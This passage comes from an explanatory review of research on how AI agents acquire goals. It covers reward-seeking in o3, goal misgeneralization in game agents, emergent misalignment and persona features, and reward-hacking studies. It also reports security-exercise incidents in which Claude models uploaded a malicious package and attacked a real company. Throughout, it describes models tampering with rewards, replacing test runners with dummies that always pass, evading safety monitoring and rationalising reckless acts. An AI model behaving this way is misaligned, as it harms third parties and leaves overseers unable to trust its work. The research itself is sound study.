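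Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of o3, from different points in training, on conflicts between the grader's style requirements and those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average, later versions followed the grader more often, though the increase was not clear on every task. The model's preference between two of the other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that the model had merely become more responsive to instructions of every kind.

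The method also detected a change in models trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests. On short programming problems, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's style by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention altering tests, so a habit of altering them can't explain the larger shifts. The cheating models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

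These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its score, but they are limited. The increase over time comes from a single training run, and OpenAI had not yet given those versions of o3 any safety training. In the toy test, the released o3 followed the reward hint less often than the late version. Most of the tasks were also short. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That training may not have made Olmo seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

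*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Anthropic's attempt to produce reward-seeking in a model the size of Claude Opus. The researchers trained the model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well when there was no clear grader. In 2024, Anthropic had reported that a model trained on a series of simpler cheats sometimes altered its own reward, in one case without telling the user.

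The model behaved well when there was no grader, which suggests that shard theory and its critics may both be partly right. The model pursued reward across many kinds of task, as the critics would expect, but mainly in situations that resembled its training. Reward-seeking may itself be a shard that a visible grader activates. That would be less alarming than a constant desire for reward, but the difference would matter little if the model thought it was always being graded.

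None of these tests shows why a model wants a high score. It might want the score for its own sake, or as a way to avoid retraining so that it can pursue some other aim later. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not follow such a crude hint, because doing so would expose it. The reply was that o3 had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, and that developers would be unlikely to retrain a model heavily over a toy example. Going for the reward might therefore have seemed safe.

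*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that wanted a high score would also stop cheating if it expected graders to catch it. Researchers could test for this by leading some of the newest models to believe that graders punish cheating and others to believe that they don't, then seeing whether the second group starts cheating again.

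## Where goals have been found inside game-playing networks

Goals are hard to find in language models, partly because the models are trained on so much text about rewards and graders. An agent trained only to play one video game is simpler. Researchers can read every number inside it, change one, and watch what the agent does next.

The reward function is not part of the trained network, and developers usually stop using it when training ends. If the trained agent has a goal, the goal must be in its weights or its activations, the numbers that the network computes from its current input. A brain, by contrast, contains its own source of reward. For thirst, *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes neurons that sense how concentrated the blood is, in places that lack the usual barrier between blood and brain.

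Developers can copy part of this arrangement. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the network receives readings from the agent's simulated body, and the reward follows the homeostatic theory. After training, such an agent could still seek food only when its energy was low, because its energy level is one of its inputs. But it would probably not respond correctly to a shortage that never came up in training, whereas the rats in the salt experiment approached the salt lever the first time they needed salt.

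### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

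This result depended heavily on the training levels. When just 2% of them had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. The reward function was the same throughout, so it alone could not have determined the agents' goals.

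*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training levels by their regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that always runs to the right has high regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else, so this method should train it on more of those levels. In simple grid worlds, such methods prevented goal misgeneralization better than training on random levels did, though not perfectly.

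An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing a different goal, or it might just be bad at the game. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a device following fixed rules about what is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random unless it hit a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

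The CoinRun agents also had an explicit value estimate. One part of the network, the critic, produced this estimate to guide training, while another part, the actor, chose the moves. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the actor went through and kept going right in all 114 cases.

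The value estimate therefore depended on the wall, while the actor moved right and the reward was given for reaching the coin. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimate would have given the wrong answer. It is also unclear whether the agent had an active goal, since a rule such as "keep moving right" would produce the same behaviour without any representation of an outcome.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

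Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split. Using three distances, they predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for walking distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the pursuit of it. That fits the shard theory of Turner, who supervised the study.

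The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

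They then raised a single activation out of 32,768, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the spot in the maze that matched that activation. They could not steer it to every spot, and spots far from its usual path to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

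Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. I would call them features that influence action, because editing them is like moving the cheese on the agent's mental map. The edit changes where the agent goes but doesn't show how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese.

Another of their interventions comes closer to testing the strength of that pull. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the agent was choosing. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but the edit often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, as it probably should have if the difference controlled how much the agent wants cheese.

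### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without being given a model of what its moves would do. The agent's network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

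The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations for single squares of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, so the agent was apparently using the time to improve its plan. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. O'Reilly and colleagues' model of human planning also works backwards from an outcome.

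To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

| What the edit changed | Agent took the long route | With random patterns |
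|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is the best evidence of an active goal in any of these agents, since the network represents a future state of the board and uses it to choose moves. However, the boxes still ended up on the targets after the edits, so the edits changed how the agent reached its goal but don't show where the network represents the goal itself.

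In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found 59 channels that store the plan, with different channels for different directions. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles send negative values back along a path until it disappears, and when two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. They found the same mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

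Activity in these channels is something like a value estimate, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But it doesn't fall as a path gets longer, even though each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A reward can therefore shape what an agent does without the agent representing what was rewarded.

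Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for plans and judges them by its own standard. The search is well documented, but the standard is harder to find because part of what looks like a preference is a side effect of how the search runs.

### A winning move that the network drops

A plan may influence an agent's choices without determining them. Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. Its most closely studied version has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). One output of the network proposes moves, and another estimates who will win. Earlier work by Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents moves that come after the one it is choosing.

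In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer, but the network finally chose another move. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, and the researchers could often read the later moves of the winning line from its activations. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose.

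Most of the winning moves began a sequence that sacrificed a piece or pawn, and the last layers tend to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had missed and miss 129 that it had solved. In a real game, Leela also runs a search that uses both outputs, and with enough search it finds these moves without the change.

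As in CoinRun, the network's action does not match its value estimate. Here the network also has a plan for the better move, but a general tendency towards caution still determines which move it makes. This tendency is a feature that influences action, and the experiment gives no evidence that the network represents safety as an outcome to reach.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal when agents are trained on a new one. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then gave 96 of the agents a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Finally, they offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

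The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, and modelled the chance that an agent prefers object A to object B as:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs, although training had never rewarded them for choosing between these objects. After the second stage, the agents were also still drawn to the colour and shape of the first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

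Their explanation is that each colour and shape has a value, and that training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4, all values start at 0, and training raises the values of the object's two features equally.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
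| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Once an agent has trained on a red cross, a black cross is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". "Red" keeps its value because the second stage doesn't correct it. The full model, which lets some features gain value faster than others, describes each agent with 10 numbers, although the networks have 4.8 million weights. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

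These results count against the dependence claim, at least for simple agents, because a preference can outlast the reward that produced it if later training never tests it. But the scores only summarise behaviour, and nobody has shown that the networks contain matching value estimates. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one type of network.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had trained a maze agent to find a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

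### Switching a want on

Brain experiments can change how much an animal wants something without changing where that thing is or how to get it. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice that had already drunk enough licked a water spout about 508 times when researchers stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 times for control mice. In *Activation of a lateral hypothalamic-ventral tegmental circuit gates motivation*, thirsty mice learned to press a lever for water. Later, when they had plenty of water in their home cages, stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus made them work for more water.

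Editing the cheese channels changes the agent's destination, and editing the Sokoban plan changes the route. The change to Leela is closer to a change in a mouse's thirst, because the network still looks ahead but gives less weight to danger. But the researchers had to calculate which way to push Leela's activations, whereas a mouse's body adjusts its thirst all day without outside help.

The effects also last for different lengths of time. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour before water arrived did not make mice drink more afterwards, whereas stimulating hunger neurons in the same way does increase later eating. The maze network has no memory, so an edit affects only the current move. An edit to the Sokoban network could last longer because its plan carries over from one move to the next.

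### One task and a few hundred steps

All these agents learned from a single source of reward, even the maze agent that pursued both cheese and a corner. A mouse may have to choose between drinking, eating and hiding from an owl. Yoshida and colleagues mention a design for agents with several needs, in which separate sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action. This design seems to work better in complex surroundings, but we can't infer from it whether training would produce the same division inside a single network.

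Episodes are also short. In Brown and Young's mazes, they last at most 200 steps, after which the agent starts again in a new maze. It never has to keep a goal for a month, drop one when circumstances change, or adopt a new one when somebody asks. These experiments also don't show that any of the agents represents its own goals, which it would have to do to endorse or reject them.

A coin, a piece of cheese and a target for a box all have a position on a grid, which makes them easy to find in a network whose activations are laid out like a map. A goal such as keeping a promise to a neighbour has no position, so researchers will need other methods to find it.

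## How a language model comes by its goals

The game-playing agents started with random weights and learned all their aims from a single source of reward. A language model begins reinforcement fine-tuning after it has learned to predict text by and about people with many kinds of aims. It can already write convincingly about keeping a promise to a neighbour, for example, before anyone has rewarded it for keeping one. Its goals could therefore come from its training text, from the example conversations that gave it a character, or from the rewards.

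### Characters from pretraining

To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. The model could not produce this without representing both people's aims, although no reward had ever depended on who got a job.

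Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, which they call personas. Each persona is stable and has its own apparent aims and manner, and the text so far determines which one the model enacts. Pretraining therefore gives a model a huge number of goals that could become active, but apparently no lasting preference among them.

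One of their experiments supports this. They wrote a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one, such as planning how to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal chances, so the preference must have come from later training. The preference also influenced what the model wrote as the user, so it isn't confined to what the assistant character says.

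Pretraining still affects which aims a finished model is likely to express. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeovers, and it is hard to see how any reward could have taught it. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that assistants behaved worse when descriptions of AI behaving badly were added to their pretraining text, and better when the added descriptions showed AI behaving well.

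### Narrow training and broad changes

Developers next train the model on conversations in which an assistant replies the way the developers want, which makes one persona, the Assistant, the default. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a little more training could change this persona drastically. They trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After this training, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

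Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they did not see it after training models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough on their own to cause it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects ranging from health to car maintenance. When GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car advice and then asked for quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers also made its behaviour broadly worse, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. The model sometimes took on a "bad boy"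 persona in its reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight unrelated questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. When they trained the models on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.5% of the answers were misaligned.

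Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Someone who slips a flaw into another person's code is probably careless or malicious, and a malicious person might also give bad medical advice. If training works like updating on evidence, Bayes' rule applies:

P(persona | answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the model starts with three possible personas for the Assistant and assigns a probability near 1 to the Assistant being honest and competent.

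| Persona | Chance of writing flawed code unasked | Probability before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 1% | 95% | 37% | 1% |
| Careless | 20% | 4% | 31% | 20% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 31% | 79% |

If the user had asked for flawed code, all three would probably have supplied it, so the example would favour none of them. Developers use this idea in inoculation prompting, where they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

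Real training doesn't fully fit this account. Thousands of examples should leave almost no doubt about the persona, yet most answers from Vetter and colleagues' models were not misaligned. A malicious character might give some harmless answers too, but Marks and colleagues also think that treating fine-tuning purely as updating on evidence is too strong.

### Personas inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for these personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They chose the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active after harmful training. They added each one to the model's activations and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most powerful, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting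 it made the retrained models behave better. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature that normally responds to attempts to turn the assistant evil produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training. In the other three models, features picked at random from those most changed by training had almost no effect.

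Another method skips the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it did not:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The result, v, is called a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use these vectors to watch for unwanted changes in character. Anthropic calls them loosely analogous to parts of the brain, but the hypothalamus would be a poor match because a persona vector does not register whether anything good or bad has happened. It describes the character the model is currently enacting, and an instruction or a few examples can change that character within a single conversation.

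To find out where the harmful features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account can explain this, since a story about a tyrant gives little evidence of how the Assistant would answer a question. But the phrasing of the AI-written text may also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

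A model can also learn a bad persona for only some situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the researchers instructed it to answer in a Python template.

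These results cast doubt on some apparent fixes. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of training on insecure code, but they tested the model on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that code-related cues still triggered misalignment after training on 10,000 good examples. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt triggered bad behaviour even when they meant the opposite. A persona that looks stable in conversation may therefore be stable only in the situations its training covered.

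### When cheating changes a model's character

Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards results, including those the model gets by cheating. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks would change a model's character more broadly. They first taught a model about some cheats, either through hints in its prompt or by training it on invented articles and blog posts. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked, and tested it for other kinds of misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

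The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in real Anthropic training environments became misaligned on every test, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard alignment training made the models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved as agents. The broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. What a model learns from being rewarded for a behaviour therefore depends partly on what it already associates with that behaviour.

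Other groups have found weaker effects.

| Study | How the models learned to cheat | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or hints, then reinforcement learning | Strong on all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | The same, with open models | Uneven |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward hacking on real coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
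| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none |

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used about 70,000 documents. One of their most misaligned models, a version of the small open model Olmo 3, failed 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% of the time. In the two largest models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't have been the only cause.

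In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of tasks without documents or hints, and both models discovered ways to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. When it could not alter the tests, it learned to replace the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. Even when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model, the models kept cheating and showed no wider change.

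Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on written examples, as Betley and colleagues had done. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, while a model trained without them may learn only a collection of tricks. They add that their own training may have been too weak or too focused on software to cause broad misalignment. Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, so learned cheating may not always stay narrow.

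### A reckless search for a flag

Four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, show how these stages can combine. In each, a Claude model was taking part in a security exercise and had to find a secret, called a flag, on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

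The active goal came from the prompt. According to Anthropic's assessment of September 2026, the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 even tried to abandon its task eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command to stop did not work, and it went on to attack other systems. It is unclear why the models gave so little weight to everything except the flag.

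Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The researchers reran this case with different kinds of evidence:

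| Added evidence | Rate of action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model mentioned ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of the reruns, although it evidently treated a lack of permission as important when someone pointed it out.

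Pretraining may have contributed, since the internet has plenty of text about hacking competitions in which participants may attack any machine they can reach. But it doesn't easily explain why similar models behaved differently. In simulations of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a better candidate. Many of the training tasks took place on imitation websites, which may have taught the models to assume that an uncertain situation is simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used that assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. It once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that the environment was "a sandbox anyway". These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended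 solution impossible. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat. It attacked a simulated copy of the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did.

However, the models don't seem to have steadily learned from rewards to make excuses. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way around a constraint, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late. If such reasoning had reliably earned rewards, it should have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

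The best clue comes from tasks that Anthropic left out when it trained the released version of Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with them and another without them, and penalised the second for asking users unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, researchers started from a checkpoint midway through training, when the model's average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. After training on a wider range of such impossible tasks, the model scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

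Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore explains the case best. It made Mythos 5 persistent without making it equally good at recognising when to stop, and that gap explains more than any new goal the training may have given the model. This conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's study of its own models. METR has since begun an independent investigation.

### Imitation and ruthlessness

Byrnes expects a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to be much worse than reckless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI able to build a company or invent a new science must have some way of finding the right actions, since random ones would fail. He thinks only two ways work in practice. An AI can imitate, predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it, or it can be a consequentialist, which has goals about outcomes and searches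 for actions that achieve them.

Byrnes expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default, because nothing in its search for ways to reach its goal excludes cruel or dishonest methods. In such an AI, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. Evolution avoided this in people by giving them social drives. An AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, since most people aren't. Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining, which is imitation, so he doesn't regard them as the main danger.

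But he thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have developed new sciences, as humanity did. The models would need some way of selecting which new ideas to keep, and he argues that this must depend on results. As they kept learning, the influence of human text would fade until only that selection process shaped them. In his view, either language models never get this far and another kind of AI does, or developers turn them into consequentialists, and he expects ruthless AI in both cases.

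His claim about today's models is open to challenge. A commenter on the post pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that papers that found it added little may be out of date. If more of a model's abilities now come from rewards, Byrnes's argument implies that the model should also be more ruthless. Mythos 5 fits that prediction, but Mythos 5.1 is more capable and behaved better. Marks and colleagues add that the persona account did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year.

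Two mathematical results from November 2026 bear on whether language models can go beyond human knowledge, because neither could have been copied from a known human solution. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Decades of earlier work had brought the best known upper bound down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model, which found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).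 Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

These proofs don't refute Byrnes, though. People chose the problems, whereas the models in his sealed world would have to find their own for centuries. Proofs are also unusually easy to check by computer, so a developer can reward correct ones, which is the kind of selection by results he thinks progress requires. We can't learn much about a model's character from the proofs either. Byrnes has no objection to ruthless chess programs, and a ruthless search for a proof is similarly harmless unless the model breaks into computers to get more processing power.

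The commenter also suggested that a model could learn to pursue results while keeping the human-like goals it started with. People pursue results too, and most aren't ruthless. Marks and colleagues give a reason to think this could happen. Pretraining has already taught the model to represent many kinds of agent, so later training can adapt one of them more easily than build a new one from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms.

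They accept that enough reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no persona. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch personas until it found one the user liked. The system as a whole would pursue the user's attention even if no persona wanted it. If so, developers could give every persona good values and still get a manipulative product.

Developers could also keep training a model's character while it learns new skills. But character training relies on what the model learned from human text, such as the fact that people who promise to be honest usually try to be. Developers can rely on that knowledge less as later training moves the weights further from where they started. Byrnes's argument is therefore more convincing for a system that learns from its own results for years than for current models, which human character still strongly influences.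 Nobody knows how much reinforcement learning it would take to remove that influence.

### Where the comparison with a brain fails

Language models differ from brains in several ways that affect their goals. The first is the order of learning. A baby feels hunger and comfort long before it understands honesty or revenge. A language model learns such concepts before it receives any reward, so it can already represent honest and vengeful characters, and a small amount of training can lead it to act like one of them. In a baby, by contrast, clumsy first grabs rewarded with juice develop into a want only after many repetitions.

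A model also cannot directly sense the source of its reward. A person can feel hunger and take it into account, but a grader's score affects the model only by changing its weights. The model can still make inferences about the grader. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at some points in training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

A language model also has no body to keep in balance. Bread becomes less attractive to a person who is filling up, and salt becomes attractive to a rat that is short of sodium. No known quantity inside a language model runs low like this, and nothing makes a flag less worth finding after ten hours of searching. The session in which the Opus 4.6 version kept trying to give up ended only when it ran out of its allowance of text. Models sometimes write as if they were distressed or panicking, but Marks and colleagues think this is probably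 because a person in the same position would.

Finally, developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. Someone who loses a friend by lying may become more honest, but a model that does harm in one conversation starts the next with the same weights. Any aim it adopted disappears unless it or its user has saved a record. Its character can still drift within a conversation. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that emotional exchanges can move a model away from its usual Assistant persona. If developers build models that keep updating their weights as they work, those models will differ less from brains in this respect and be closer to the ones in Byrnes's sealed world.

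## Reward and value signals inside language models

A language model cannot observe the grader that scores it, but it might learn to predict the score. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report that models contain "value neurons", which estimate how likely an answer is to succeed, and "dopamine neurons", which respond when an answer is going better or worse than expected. If these neurons function like the brain cells they are named after, language models have an internal reward system.

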